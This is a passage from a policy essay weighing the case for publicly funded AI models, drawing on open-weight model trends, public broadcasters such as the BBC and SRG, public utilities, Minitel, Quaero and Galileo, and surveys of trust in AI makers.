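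Those tests would have to cover safety. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building software attacks, the model never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. An agency that offered such a model to the public would have to add its own filters.

In one respect, adapted weights give an agency more control than a bought service. UK AISI notes that the provider can't change or withdraw a model once somebody is running it. Lambert heard from AI researchers who kept using GLM-5.2 for weeks after its release partly for this reason. The choice looks roughly like this:

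| | Buy access | Adapt open weights | Train a fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distance from the frontier | Little or none | Roughly 4–10 months, plus time to adapt | About 2 years for Apertus 1.0 |
| Training data that outsiders can inspect | Usually none | Only what the agency adds | All or nearly all |
| Who decides when to change the model | The supplier | The agency | The agency |
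| What the service depends on | The supplier's terms | New weights from others | Continued public funding |

The third premise, that public bodies can't keep up with the frontier, is therefore much stronger for governments that insist on a fully open model than for those willing to adapt someone else's. A government that adapts an open model can stay about a year behind the frontier on a modest budget, but it gives up much of the transparency that was supposed to distinguish a public model from a commercial one. South Korea rejected this approach when it disqualified Naver for borrowing a single component.

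### Whether companies will keep releasing weights

Some of the biggest suppliers of open models already offer their strongest models only through a paid interface. Epoch's index lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus this way, along with Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026. Meta's Llama models had for years been a standard starting point for public projects such as Lisbon's.

Other Chinese developers still publish their best weights, but they have reasons to stop. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI put its market value at about $65 billion in July, roughly 600 times its 2025 revenue. At that price, shareholders presumably expect the company to earn far more from its models. The House committee reports that new Chinese licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered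 restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

Safety concerns could also end the releases. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at attacking software. Epoch later used the released model to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. After results like these, a company or government might decide that a two-week delay isn't enough. That would probably affect the most capable models first, so smaller ones good enough for translation or office work might stay available longer.

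Western companies have recently released more open models. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, a downloadable model that it presents as an American alternative to Chinese ones. The Rundown AI reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Ergo on two programming tests, so a government that refuses Chinese models may have to accept a somewhat longer lag. But with suppliers in China, Europe and the United States, it is less likely that all of them will stop releasing open models at the same time.

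If they did stop, a public body would keep the weights it had already downloaded. A model six months behind would take another 18 months to fall as far behind as Apertus was at launch, assuming nobody improved it. The public body could slow the decline with further training, as Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 without replacing its base model, but only if it employed people who knew how. A country that mostly adapts foreign models therefore still has a reason to fund a team like the one behind Apertus, even if few people use that team's model.

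## What public broadcasters and utilities show about legitimacy under competition

The second premise of the argument against public models is that a public model needs wide use to justify its funding. A country can have good reasons to fund a team like the one behind Apertus even if few people use its model, but taxpayers may not accept those reasons. No public AI service is old enough to test the premise, but public broadcasters have competed with commercial rivals for decades, and governments have also paid for power lines, broadband, a search project and navigation satellites.

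### The popularity dilemma

A broadcaster that everyone must pay for has to reach nearly everyone, or people who never watch will ask why they are paying. The surest way to reach a wide audience is to show popular programmes such as talent contests and football, which commercial channels show too. Critics then object that the public is paying for something the market already supplies. If the broadcaster concentrates on programmes that commercial channels neglect, it answers those critics but loses viewers, which weakens the case for charging everyone.

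The BBC had no television rival until 1955, when the advertising-funded ITV opened. Within two years, the BBC's share of viewing in homes that could receive both had fallen below 30 per cent. The government kept the licence fee anyway, and by 1962 the BBC's ratings had recovered with the help of more popular comedy and drama. That year, an official inquiry led by the industrialist Harry Pilkington criticised ITV's programmes as trivial and recommended giving the next channel to the BBC.

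The BBC's popular programmes drew the opposite complaint. In 2015 a government consultation paper questioned its purchase of *The Voice*, a singing contest from abroad similar to ITV's *The X Factor*. The *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), by MPs on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, calls for a broadcaster that can compete with the American giants, but also says the BBC should spend more wisely when it competes for programmes.

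Public AI projects face a similar choice. South Korea's AI for All aims for popularity, so critics can object that ChatGPT is already free. Apertus concentrates on openness and neglected languages, which exposes it to the criticism that hardly anyone uses it. The dilemma is a little easier for AI because a channel can show only one programme at a time, whereas one model can both suggest recipes and translate Romansh. But training budgets are limited, and Apertus's progress in Romansh came with losses in other languages.

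Jackson (2024), in *Expanding Access to Public AI Models*, sees the pressure to be popular as useful. Jackson argues that the licence fee gave the BBC a reason to get people to buy radios and then to keep audiences high, and that public AI institutions should likewise depend on usage for their running costs. Tying funding to usage would discourage a public laboratory from building things nobody wants. It would also push the laboratory towards the kind of general chatbot that companies already offer, unless the funding rules gave extra weight to users whom companies serve badly.

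### More people use the BBC than pay for it

In 1981, when Britain had three television channels, the BBC's two accounted for about half of all viewing. By 2010, with hundreds of channels, the BBC's share was about a third. Its reach held up much better because reach includes occasional users. According to the BBC's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement* (2026), 94 per cent of adults use the BBC each month and 81 per cent each week.

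Fewer than 80 per cent of households pay for it, however. The number of licences has fallen to its lowest since 1999, according to ThePrint's *British people aren't paying for BBC* (2026), while the price has gone up:

| | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences in force | 24.81 million | 24.10 million | 23.25 million |
| Annual fee | £159 | £159 | £174.50 |
| Licence income | £3,800 million | £3,660 million | £3,879 million |
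| Households declaring that they need no licence | 2.48 million | 3.29 million | 3.70 million |

A household needs a licence if it watches live television on any channel or uses iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. The number of licences therefore depends on how many households there are, what share of them watch in these ways, and what share of those pay. Figures from the BBC make it possible to separate these causes for the two years to 2025–26:

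1. The share of households that needed a licence fell from 91.45 to 87.22 per cent, which on its own would have cut licences by 4.6 per cent.
2. The share of those that paid barely changed, rising from 87.96 to 88.07 per cent.
3. Licences actually fell by 3.5 per cent, so growth in the number of households must have made up about 1 per cent.

The whole net loss therefore came from households that gave up live television and iPlayer. In the two years before that, the BBC lost nearly as many licences to rising evasion as to the change in viewing.

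The number of people who owe the licence fee has shrunk more than the BBC's audience, because the fee is tied to a way of watching television that is going out of use. A family that drops ITV and Sky for Netflix can stop paying even if it reads the BBC's news site every morning. Younger people are the exception. The BBC's weekly reach among 16- to 34-year-olds fell from 67 to 63 per cent in a single year, and they now spend only a quarter of their video time with all British broadcasters combined.

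Political decisions also reduced the BBC's funding. In 2024–25 licence income was £1.2 billion lower in real terms than in 2017. The BBC attributes this to falling licence sales, a two-year freeze in the fee, and the end of government funding for free licences for poorer people over 75. Ministers were responsible for the last two. In evidence to MPs published by UK Parliament, the government conceded that over about 15 years the fee was frozen more often than not.

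Most politicians are responding to the BBC's loss of payers by looking for ways to save it rather than winding it down, which suggests that wide use is not the only justification for public money. The current charter, which sets out the BBC's purpose and how it is governed, expires on 31 December 2027, according to the UK government's *Britain's story the next chapter*. The MPs' committee warns of "managed decline" if nothing changes. In the House of Lords, the Communications and Digital Committee insists in *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026) that any new duties come with enough money, or with an admission that the BBC will have to do less elsewhere.

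The government may make more non-users pay the BBC licence fee. C21Media's *UK streaming customers reportedly face paying BBC licence fee under government plan* (2026) describes a proposal to charge people who use Netflix, Prime Video or Disney+, whether or not they use the BBC. Hibbs's *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'* (2026) reports that the speculation fuelled a petition with 600,000 signatures. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that the government hadn't decided, but that any new system should protect "a critical national resource".

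The Media Reform Coalition's *A blueprint for permanent decline* objects to the review itself, arguing that a rushed public survey followed by private negotiations does nothing to protect the BBC's democratic legitimacy. This is a complaint about what Scharpf calls input legitimacy, and the BBC could face it even with excellent ratings.

A public AI model funded by general taxes wouldn't lose income automatically when people stopped using it, as the BBC does when households give up live television and stop paying the licence fee. The government would have to decide to cut its funding, which gives an unpopular model some protection but leaves it more exposed to a hostile minister.

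### What Swiss voters did with the broadcasting fee

Switzerland provides an unusually direct test of a public broadcaster's legitimacy because its citizens have voted twice on funding for SRG, the public broadcaster. In March 2018, 71.6 per cent rejected abolishing the broadcasting fee. In March 2026, 61.9 per cent rejected cutting it from 335 to 200 francs a year.

After the first vote, researchers asked people how they had voted and how often they used SRG. Tresch, Lauener and Scaperrotta (2018), in *VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 4. März 2018*, found a large difference:

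| Use of SRG radio or television | Voters in the sample | Voted to abolish the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 901 | 20% |
| At least once a week | 243 | 39% |
| Less than weekly or never | 52 | 70% |

People who don't use a public service are evidently much less willing to pay for it, which supports the second premise, but there were few of them. If a third of voters had used SRG daily, a third weekly and a third less often, and each group had voted as it did in 2018, about 43 per cent would have voted for abolition and the fee would still have survived. This assumes that people who stopped using SRG would vote like those who already avoided it. Some of the 52 may have avoided it because they disliked its politics, in which case a drop in use would reduce support for the fee by less than calculated here.

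Only 38 per cent of people under 30 used SRG daily, compared with 70 per cent of everyone surveyed, yet they were the age group least likely to vote for abolition, at 20 per cent. They rated the programmes as highly as older people did. Many of them seem to have been willing to pay for something they thought was good but didn't use much.

That support may have weakened since. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse März 2026* (2026), a survey conducted after the 2026 vote, found that 43 per cent of voters under 30 and 45 per cent of those in their thirties backed the cut. But cutting a fee is a milder step than abolishing it, so the two votes don't show how far opinion moved.

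Yes-voters most often gave reasons related to price for supporting the cut. When asked for their main reason, 16 per cent said the fee was too expensive, 15 per cent complained of one-sided or left-wing coverage, and 8 per cent (only about 3 per cent of all voters) said they didn't use SRG. According to DW, the Swiss fee is the highest in the world, so people could easily object to the price without wanting to lose the broadcaster.

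Trust in SRG was the factor most closely linked to how people voted. Among people with very low to low trust, 86 per cent voted for the cut, compared with 11 per cent of those with very high trust. Support also rose from 9 per cent on the far left to 75 per cent on the far right.

The argument that won the broadest agreement across these divisions was about other people's needs. Almost three-quarters of the fee income comes from German-speaking Switzerland, which gets back less than half of it, so the fee pays for French, Italian and Romansh programmes that those regions couldn't support alone. In 2026, 72 per cent of voters, including 46 per cent of those who voted to cut the fee, agreed that it was a sign of solidarity with smaller parts of the country. Supporters of a public model that serves a small language could appeal to the same feeling without pretending that most taxpayers will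 use it.

SRG still faces a funding cut, because the government had tried to head off the 2026 proposal by promising to lower the fee to 312 francs in 2027 and 300 in 2029. Zeller (2026) reports in *Popular initiative to halve SRG funding clearly rejected* that the government also wants SRG to focus more on information, education and culture when its licence comes up for renewal. That pushes SRG towards the distinctive side of the dilemma. SRG can probably withstand this for now, since its news alone reaches 63 per cent of people in German- and French-speaking Switzerland each week, according to fög's *SRG Factsheet Forschungsbefunde 2026* (2026).

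### How federal funding ended in the United States

American public broadcasting lost its federal money for reasons mostly unrelated to its audience. Since 1967 the Corporation for Public Broadcasting had passed federal funds to the networks NPR and PBS and to local stations. In May 2025 President Trump issued an order against "biased media" in which he called the funding "outdated and unnecessary", according to the Washington Examiner's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to ‘wind-down’ operations after rescissions cuts* (2025). That July, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already set aside for the next two years. The vote was largely along party lines, according to Michigan Public's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting says it's shutting down* (2025).

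The funding cost taxpayers about $1.60 per person a year, so saving money can't have been the main motive for cutting it, even though the cut was part of a $9 billion savings package. Trump did cite competition, contrasting today's media with those of 1967, but listeners and viewers had as many alternatives under presidents who kept the funding. The difference was that a party that considered the broadcasters biased now controlled the White House and both houses of Congress.

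CJR's *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means* (2026) reports that the corporation moved to dissolve in January 2026 and that the system had more than 1,500 local stations. Many of these stations kept operating because they also rely on donations and sponsors. Most public AI models have no similar funding to fall back on. A public chatbot could therefore keep its users, stay near the frontier, and still shut down because a new government dislikes some of its answers.

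### Power for farms

Public utilities seldom had to compete for customers, because private companies had often left people without service. By 1930, nearly 90 per cent of American urban homes had electricity, but only about 10 per cent of farms did, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. Private utilities saw little profit in running miles of wire to a few scattered customers.

The Rural Electrification Administration, which President Franklin Roosevelt set up in 1935, lent money on easy terms, mostly to cooperatives that farmers formed to build their own lines. These terms greatly reduced what each farm had to pay for its line. Suppose a mile of line cost $1,000 and served three farms, or $333 each. A company that wanted its money back in ten years with 8 per cent interest would have to collect about $50 a year from each farm to cover the line alone. A cooperative that borrowed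 at 3 per cent over 25 years would need about $19. In a town with 50 homes to the mile, the company would need about $3 a year from each home.

By the early 1950s about nine in ten farms had electricity. Few farmers cared whether their cooperative was as efficient as a city utility, because they were comparing it with kerosene lamps. *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* likens the divide between people with and without electricity to today's unequal access to frontier AI. The comparison works better for languages that commercial models handle badly than for AI in general, since anyone with a phone can already use a good chatbot for free. Power lines also didn't become obsolete. A line built in 1938 delivered the same current as a new one, so a cooperative that took 25 years to repay its loan still had useful lines at the end.

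### A yardstick for private prices

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and generate power in a poor region of the South. Roosevelt also wanted public power to serve as a yardstick for private companies' prices. The TVA charged households 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 each month, when the national average was about 5.5 cents. Neighbouring private utilities cut their rates and recovered some of the lost revenue because their customers then used more electricity.

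Economists later worked out how a regulator could use such comparisons systematically. In yardstick competition, the regulator lets each company charge the average cost of the *other* companies:

**p_i = (sum of the other companies' costs) / (n − 1)**

Here p_i is the price that company i may charge, and n is the number of companies. Suppose three utilities have costs of 4, 5 and 6 cents. The most expensive may charge only 4.5 cents, so it loses money until it becomes more efficient. The cheapest may charge 5.5 cents and keeps the difference. No company can raise its own price by letting its costs rise.

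The method is fair only if the companies do comparable work in comparable conditions. Private utilities said the TVA failed this test because it borrowed cheaply, paid less tax and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control. Their criticism had some merit, and the TVA's rates probably made private power look more overpriced than it was. In 1939 the main private utility in Tennessee sold its electricity business to the TVA and local public bodies, so from then on most of the private companies that could be compared with the TVA were outside the region.

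A public AI model could give governments a yardstick for prices even if nobody used it. The Apertus team publishes how much computing it uses, which gives governments some idea of what a model of that quality should cost when they negotiate with suppliers. The comparison is weaker than it is for electricity, because an answer from Apertus isn't interchangeable with one from a frontier model in the way that kilowatt-hours are. A supplier can say that its higher price pays for higher quality, and that argument becomes more convincing as the capability gap widens.

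### Chattanooga's broadband

Chattanooga, Tennessee, set up its Electric Power Board in 1935 to distribute power from the Tennessee Valley Authority. In 2010 the board became one of the first American providers to offer one-gigabit-per-second internet to every home and business in its area. A federal grant of about $111 million and a large bond issue paid for much of the fibre network. Comcast, which already sold broadband in the city, had sued to stop the network and lost.

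The service attracted more than 100,000 customers, although people could choose Comcast, which kept increasing its own speeds. The board could keep up because the expensive part of its network, the fibre, can carry much faster signals once engineers replace the equipment at each end. By late 2015 the board was selling ten-gigabit connections. The fibre also links automatic switches that route electricity around damaged lines, so even Comcast's customers have shorter power cuts.

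An AI model is more like the equipment than the fibre, because its owner has to replace it every year or two. The lasting parts of a public AI service are its searchable documents, its links to government records and its staff's knowledge. A city that invests mainly in these can switch to a better model when one appears, as Liip did in Zurich.

Other municipal networks have done badly. Provo, Utah, spent about $39 million on one and sold it to Google for one dollar in 2013. Chattanooga shows that a city can keep up with an improving competitor, but it had a large grant and an electricity business that could use the same fibre, and most cities have neither.

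### Minitel, Quaero and Galileo

France and the EU have also paid for technology that faced a fast-moving foreign rival, with three very different results.

Minitel was a small terminal with a screen and keyboard that connected to online services over the telephone line. The French state telephone authority began giving it away in the early 1980s in place of the printed directory. By the end of that decade, the investment had reached an estimated 8 billion francs, or €1.2 billion. Users paid by the minute on their telephone bill, and the authority passed most of the money to whoever ran the service, which made it easy for businesses to earn money online. People used Minitel to book trains, check bank accounts and chat with strangers. At its height in the 1990s, it had around 25 million users.

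The World Wide Web was far more capable by the end of that decade, with pictures, faster connections and sites from all over the world. Yet France Télécom didn't close Minitel until June 2012, and about two million people still used it in 2010. It declined slowly because it was simple and familiar and had payment built in. A public AI service that people already relied on could probably last for some time after better ones appeared. But people had more than ten years to get used to Minitel before the web reached the public, whereas a public chatbot that opens now has to draw people away from services they already use.

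France and Germany announced Quaero in 2005, and politicians and the press presented it as Europe's answer to Google. Germany soon left to run its own programme. In 2008 the European Commission approved €99 million in French aid towards the project's total budget of about €199 million. By then Quaero was a research programme on searching and translating speech, images and video. It ended in 2013 without offering the public a general search engine.

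Quaero's researchers produced useful tools, but the public had no reason to defend the project because it gave them nothing to use. Google, meanwhile, benefited from the same kind of user feedback that now helps commercial AI companies. As with Lucie, politicians promised a rival to the market leader while the engineers were doing research.

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, cost far more than either and has lasted. GPS was already free to everyone, but Europe wanted its own system because the American military controls GPS. A partnership with private companies collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the full cost. The first services began in December 2016, eight years later than planned, and by 2020 the programme had cost more than €10 billion.

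Billions of phones now use Galileo, mostly without their owners knowing. Modern receivers combine signals from several systems, and more satellites make positioning more reliable, so Galileo doesn't have to beat GPS to be useful. When Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, most people noticed nothing because their phones fell back on GPS. EU law also requires new phones and cars sold in Europe to support Galileo for locating emergency callers. Galileo also offers things that GPS doesn't give civilians, including a free correction service accurate to about 20 centimetres.

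### Sorting the cases by three questions

These cases differ in how freely people can switch, whether the rival improves every year, and whether the public service offers something the rival doesn't.

| Case | Can users switch freely? | Does the rival improve every year? | Does it offer something the rival doesn't? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Yes | Yes | Partly | Wide use, fewer payers |
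| SRG | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially in smaller languages | Fee kept but falling |
| US public broadcasting | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially local programmes | Federal funding ended |
| Rural electrification | No rival in most places | No | Yes | Lasted |
| TVA | Mostly no | Slowly | Yes, low prices | Lasted |
| Chattanooga | Yes | Yes | Yes, speed at first | Lasted |
| Minitel | Yes, once the web arrived | Yes | Less and less | Closed in 2012 |
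| Quaero | Yes | Yes | No public product | Ended in 2013 |
| Galileo | No need, as phones use both | Slowly | Yes | Lasted |

The last question seems to matter most. SRG and Chattanooga have survived, even though users were free to switch and rivals improved, because they supply something people value and can't easily get elsewhere. Minitel lost its users as its advantages disappeared. But politics can still harm a distinctive service, as it did the American broadcasters. Nine well-known cases can't establish a general rule, particularly as people tend to remember dramatic successes and failures and forget the services that just carried on.

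The second premise looks too strong on this evidence. Wide use helps, since non-users in the Swiss figures are much less willing to pay. But voters and politicians have also supported services for the sake of other people, or to avoid depending on a foreign power. Wide use was also not enough to save Minitel or the American public broadcasters' federal funding.

Public AI projects fall in different places on the same questions:

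| AI service | Can users switch freely? | Does the rival improve every year? | Does it offer something the rival doesn't? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public chatbot | Yes | Yes | Little, apart from who runs it | Minitel after the web arrived |
| Assistant that issues certificates or files claims | Only for other tasks | Yes | Yes | Chattanooga |
| Model for a neglected language | Yes | Yes | Yes, until companies catch up | SRG |
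| Fallback in case foreign suppliers withdraw | Few use it daily | Yes | Yes, independence | Galileo |

Galileo is a poor precedent for governments that worry about depending on American AI companies, because AI models become outdated much faster than satellite navigation. Navigation satellites last for more than ten years and position fixes don't become obsolete, so Galileo could arrive eight years late and still be useful. A fallback model that arrived eight years late would be useless, and even one that arrived on time would need regular replacement. Phones also combine Galileo's signals with those of GPS, whereas an AI service usually sends each question to one model, so a weaker model adds less to a stronger one than Galileo adds to GPS.

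Public AI has an advantage that none of the broadcasters had. The BBC can't take Netflix's best series, improve it and show it as its own, but a public body can do roughly that with an open-weight model. It can therefore spend most of its money on the work that companies neglect.

Once the BBC has made and transmitted a programme, another million viewers cost it almost nothing, so popularity is an easy way to justify the licence fee. But a chatbot costs more to run as people use it more, so a government that seeks a mass audience to show that its model deserves public money will also have more spending to justify.

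## Can trust in a model's makers survive a capability gap?

The fourth premise of the argument against public models is that trust in a model's makers doesn't make up for a capability gap. Provenance could earn that trust in several ways:

- The maker may have better motives. A university has no advertising to sell and no shareholders to satisfy, so people may expect fewer attempts to manipulate them.
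- The maker may have obtained its training data lawfully. Authors care about this, and so does an agency that doesn't want to defend its supplier's methods in court.
- Local law may apply, so that someone whose data leaks has a regulator to complain to.
- Outsiders may be able to inspect the data and code and check what the maker says about them.

These are reasons to think that a model is well meant, but they don't show that its answers are right. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a survey of public attitudes to AI, asked respondents to rate separately whether AI would be accurate, whether it would have a positive effect on most people, and whether it would be safe to use. It then combined the ratings into one index of trust. A public model could score well on such an index even if people doubted its accuracy.

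A label showing where a model comes from seems to affect trust in its motives more than trust in its answers. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot presented as either the American DiscoveryAI or the Chinese ZhengheAI. Both were GPT-4o. Before the debate, participants trusted the "Chinese" model less in the way they would trust a person, but they trusted its functioning just as much. The label made no reliable difference to how far the chatbot changed their minds.

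### How wrong answers damage trust in the maker

Mistakes reduce trust in a model's answers, and they can also make people suspect its motives. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 63 people had a consistently helpful AI adviser and 78 had one whose help was mixed. On average, people rated the helpful adviser 5.4 for reliability and 3.5 for deceptiveness, and the mixed one 4.0 for reliability and 4.8 for deceptiveness. The researchers told participants at the end that their adviser might have had instructions to mislead them, so some of the suspicion may have been justified, and people may be more forgiving of honest mistakes.

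Whether a mistake harms trust in a model's maker should depend on what could explain the mistake. Suppose someone thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that a government chatbot is impartial. The chatbot then gives a wrong answer about a minister's record, a mistake that a slanted chatbot would make twice as often as an impartial one. The odds fall to 9 to 2, and after three such mistakes they are 9 to 8, which is nearly even. Three mistakes in multiplication would leave the odds at 9 to 1, because political slant doesn't make a chatbot worse at arithmetic.

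The makers of a public chatbot have a particular reason to worry about factual errors, because it gets many questions about taxes, benefits and politicians, where the state has an interest in the answer. Xu and colleagues tested the larger Apertus 1.5 on short factual questions without documents to consult. It answered 23 per cent correctly, declined 17 per cent and gave false answers to 60 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for version 1.0. Version 1.5 was much better at recognising questions about things that don't exist, which it declined to answer 88 per cent of the time, up from 62 per cent. A city can reduce factual errors by having the model answer from official pages, though the Zurich tests show that some errors remain.

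### When good provenance outweighs a weaker answer

Companies already weigh these things against each other. Before Apertus came out, the Swiss industry association Swissmem expected firms to compare the speed, accuracy and depth of its answers with the benefits of transparency and data security, according to Swissinfo. For a single task, the choice comes down to a simple rule. A user should pick the public model if

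**V > (e_public − e_commercial) × c**

Here V is the value the user places on provenance for that task, e is the share of answers each model gets wrong, and c is the cost of a wrong answer.

Suppose a clerk needs to translate a confidential page. A public model on the office's own computers gets 6 per cent of pages wrong, a commercial online service gets 4 per cent wrong, and each bad page costs $10 to correct. The public model's extra errors therefore cost 20 cents a page (2 per cent of $10). But before using the online service, the clerk must remove names by hand, which takes $3 of staff time. The public model is the better choice as long as the gap in error rates stays below 30 percentage points. Ticino chose Apertus for work much like this. But a commercial open-weight model on the same computers would also save the $3, so most of V here comes from keeping the data in the office, and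 very little comes from who made the model.

Now suppose a programmer has to fix a fault that runs through several files. The commercial model succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the public one 40 per cent, and each failure wastes two hours, worth $120. On average, using the public model therefore costs an extra $48 per task. A programmer who values provenance at $5 for this task is better off with the commercial model. The public model would make sense only if provenance were worth more than $48, perhaps because the code is secret.

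The size of the gap at the frontier says little about either case, because the same difference in ability matters much more on some tasks than on others. Suppose the commercial model's odds of success are always ten times the public model's, which equals 400 points on the scale that the US testing centre CAISI uses. If a wrong answer costs $10, the rule gives these results:

| Public model succeeds | Commercial model succeeds | Gap in points | Provenance must be worth more than |
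|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | $0.09 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 8.9 | $0.89 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 | $4.09 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 42.6 | $4.26 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 | $0.82 |

A commercial model's advantage over a public model on any task can't exceed the public model's error rate. If the public model succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the gap is at most one percentage point. This protects public models in routine work, but people also bring harder tasks to chatbots as the best ones improve, and they may then prefer to use one chatbot for everything.

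Users may also give provenance less weight than would be best for society. Someone who picks the weaker model bears all the consequences of its errors, while much of the benefit of lawful training data goes to writers and photographers. A public administration can take those benefits into account when it chooses a model for its staff, but individuals at home have less reason to.

### Trust in universities, governments and companies

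The largest survey on who should develop AI, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered over 48,000 people, as Knowles (2025) reports in *Global study reveals public trust is lagging growing AI adoption*. Respondents said how confident they were that different organisations would develop and use AI in the public's best interests:

| Organisation | Low confidence, advanced economies | High confidence, advanced economies | Low confidence, emerging economies | High confidence, emerging economies |
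|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 15% | 50% | 12% | 58% |
| Healthcare institutions | 22% | 41% | 20% | 47% |
| Big technology companies | 36% | 30% | 16% | 55% |
| Other commercial organisations | 40% | 23% | 25% | 39% |
| National government | 42% | 26% | 35% | 39% |

People in advanced economies trust technology companies slightly more than their governments but far less than universities. A public model may therefore be better received if universities present it as their own, as with Apertus, than if a ministry does.

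Confidence in government also varies widely. At least half of respondents lacked it in 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Italy and Spain, while 65 to 90 per cent had it in countries such as Norway, India and China. Trust in governments to regulate AI also varies, from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey.

People who had more confidence in these organisations were also more likely to use AI. The correlation was moderate, at 0.40, which corresponds to 16 per cent of the variation in use. It covers AI in general, so it doesn't show that people choose a particular model because they trust its maker.

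People also say they care which country a model comes from. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and found that they trusted models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. More than three-quarters thought it important to keep their data in their own country. But most of those who said they distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

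Some people care more about where a model runs than about who made it. In an August 2025 survey of more than 1,000 users by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 71 per cent of American respondents and 87 per cent of those in the EU were willing to use Chinese models, but more than half of the American and EU respondents would do so only on infrastructure outside China (Jiang, *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, South China Morning Post). A public body could meet that condition by running an open-weight model itself.

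### What people would pay for

The best test of the fourth premise would be an experiment in which people choose between assistants that differ in accuracy, maker and country. The closest study varies none of these. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and gave each of them six choices between two imaginary subscription plans. The plans differed in price and in how the company handled conversations. From the choices, Zou estimated how much more people would pay each month for each guarantee:

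| Guarantee | Average value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in the answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

People valued privacy from human reviewers at $9.45 a month for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 a month for highly sensitive ones, so V in the rule changes with the task.

If the three values can be added together, an assistant with all three guarantees is worth about $20 a month more than an equally good one with none. That could make up for a fairly large gap in quality. But a company can offer the same guarantees, and the public model would then have no advantage. The figures also come from hypothetical purchases. More than 80 per cent of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

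Ignorance may explain part of the difference, since about 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. People who did know used more privacy tools than equally concerned people who didn't. A public model with clearly explained data rules might therefore win over some people who already care about privacy but don't know what they have agreed to.

Zou's results also suggest that a good reputation may not be enough to keep users' trust. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41 per cent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. For ChatGPT the difference was 24 points. Use may build trust, or people may start using the assistants they already trust, and a single survey can't separate the two. If use builds trust, people might try a public model because of who made it, but whether they kept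 trusting it would depend largely on its answers.

### Foreign and domestic AI in China

Some evidence on how organisations act when they care where a model comes from is available from China. CUHK Business School's *When data security drives AI preference* describes a study of more than 28,000 dialogues between listed Chinese firms and their investors, from January 2022 to June 2025. Investors often ask whether a firm uses a particular AI model, and the study compared firms' answers about foreign and domestic models.

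Firms that were reluctant to use foreign models but keen on domestic ones tended to use many data-related terms in their annual reports, presumably because data is especially valuable to them. Cost didn't explain the preference. Firms did use foreign AI, but mostly for work they considered low-risk, such as customer service and translation. In Ticino, however, translation was the sensitive task, so what the documents contain evidently matters more than the kind of task.

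This fits the choice rule well, but it isn't a clean test of trust. Chinese law restricts sending data abroad, and OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in China and withdrew completely in 2024. Firms also had a reason to tell investors they preferred Chinese models, because share prices rose significantly when firms announced they were adopting AI, especially in strategic industries, but announcements about foreign AI brought no such gain.

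Many firms held back from AI at first and adopted it much faster once DeepSeek's models arrived in early 2025. Concern about data kept them away from foreign AI, but evidently didn't lead many of them to adopt the weaker domestic models available before then. The researchers consider the remaining gap with American models "quite small" for many business uses. This suggests that a public model that is slightly behind can win users because of who made it, but one that is far behind probably can't.

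Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports that 17 of 20 regular AI users interviewed in Shanghai between January and March 2025 strongly preferred Chinese assistants, rarely for technical reasons. An office worker said she could defend her rights as a citizen if something went wrong with her data in China, but wouldn't know whom to call if it leaked to the United States. A teacher chose the Chinese assistant Doubao because it felt like "supporting our own team".

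A product manager used DeepSeek for his company's work but sometimes opened ChatGPT for more creative tasks. Many of the firms also didn't rely on one trusted model for everything. The sample was small and came partly from community contacts, and DeepSeek became a source of national pride during those months, so enthusiasm for Chinese models may have been unusually high.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

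In early 2026 many Americans left ChatGPT over OpenAI's conduct. The QuitGPT campaign began in early February, after a report that OpenAI's president had given $25 million to a political group supporting President Trump. According to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*, the organisers claimed that more than 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions, but nobody has verified that number.

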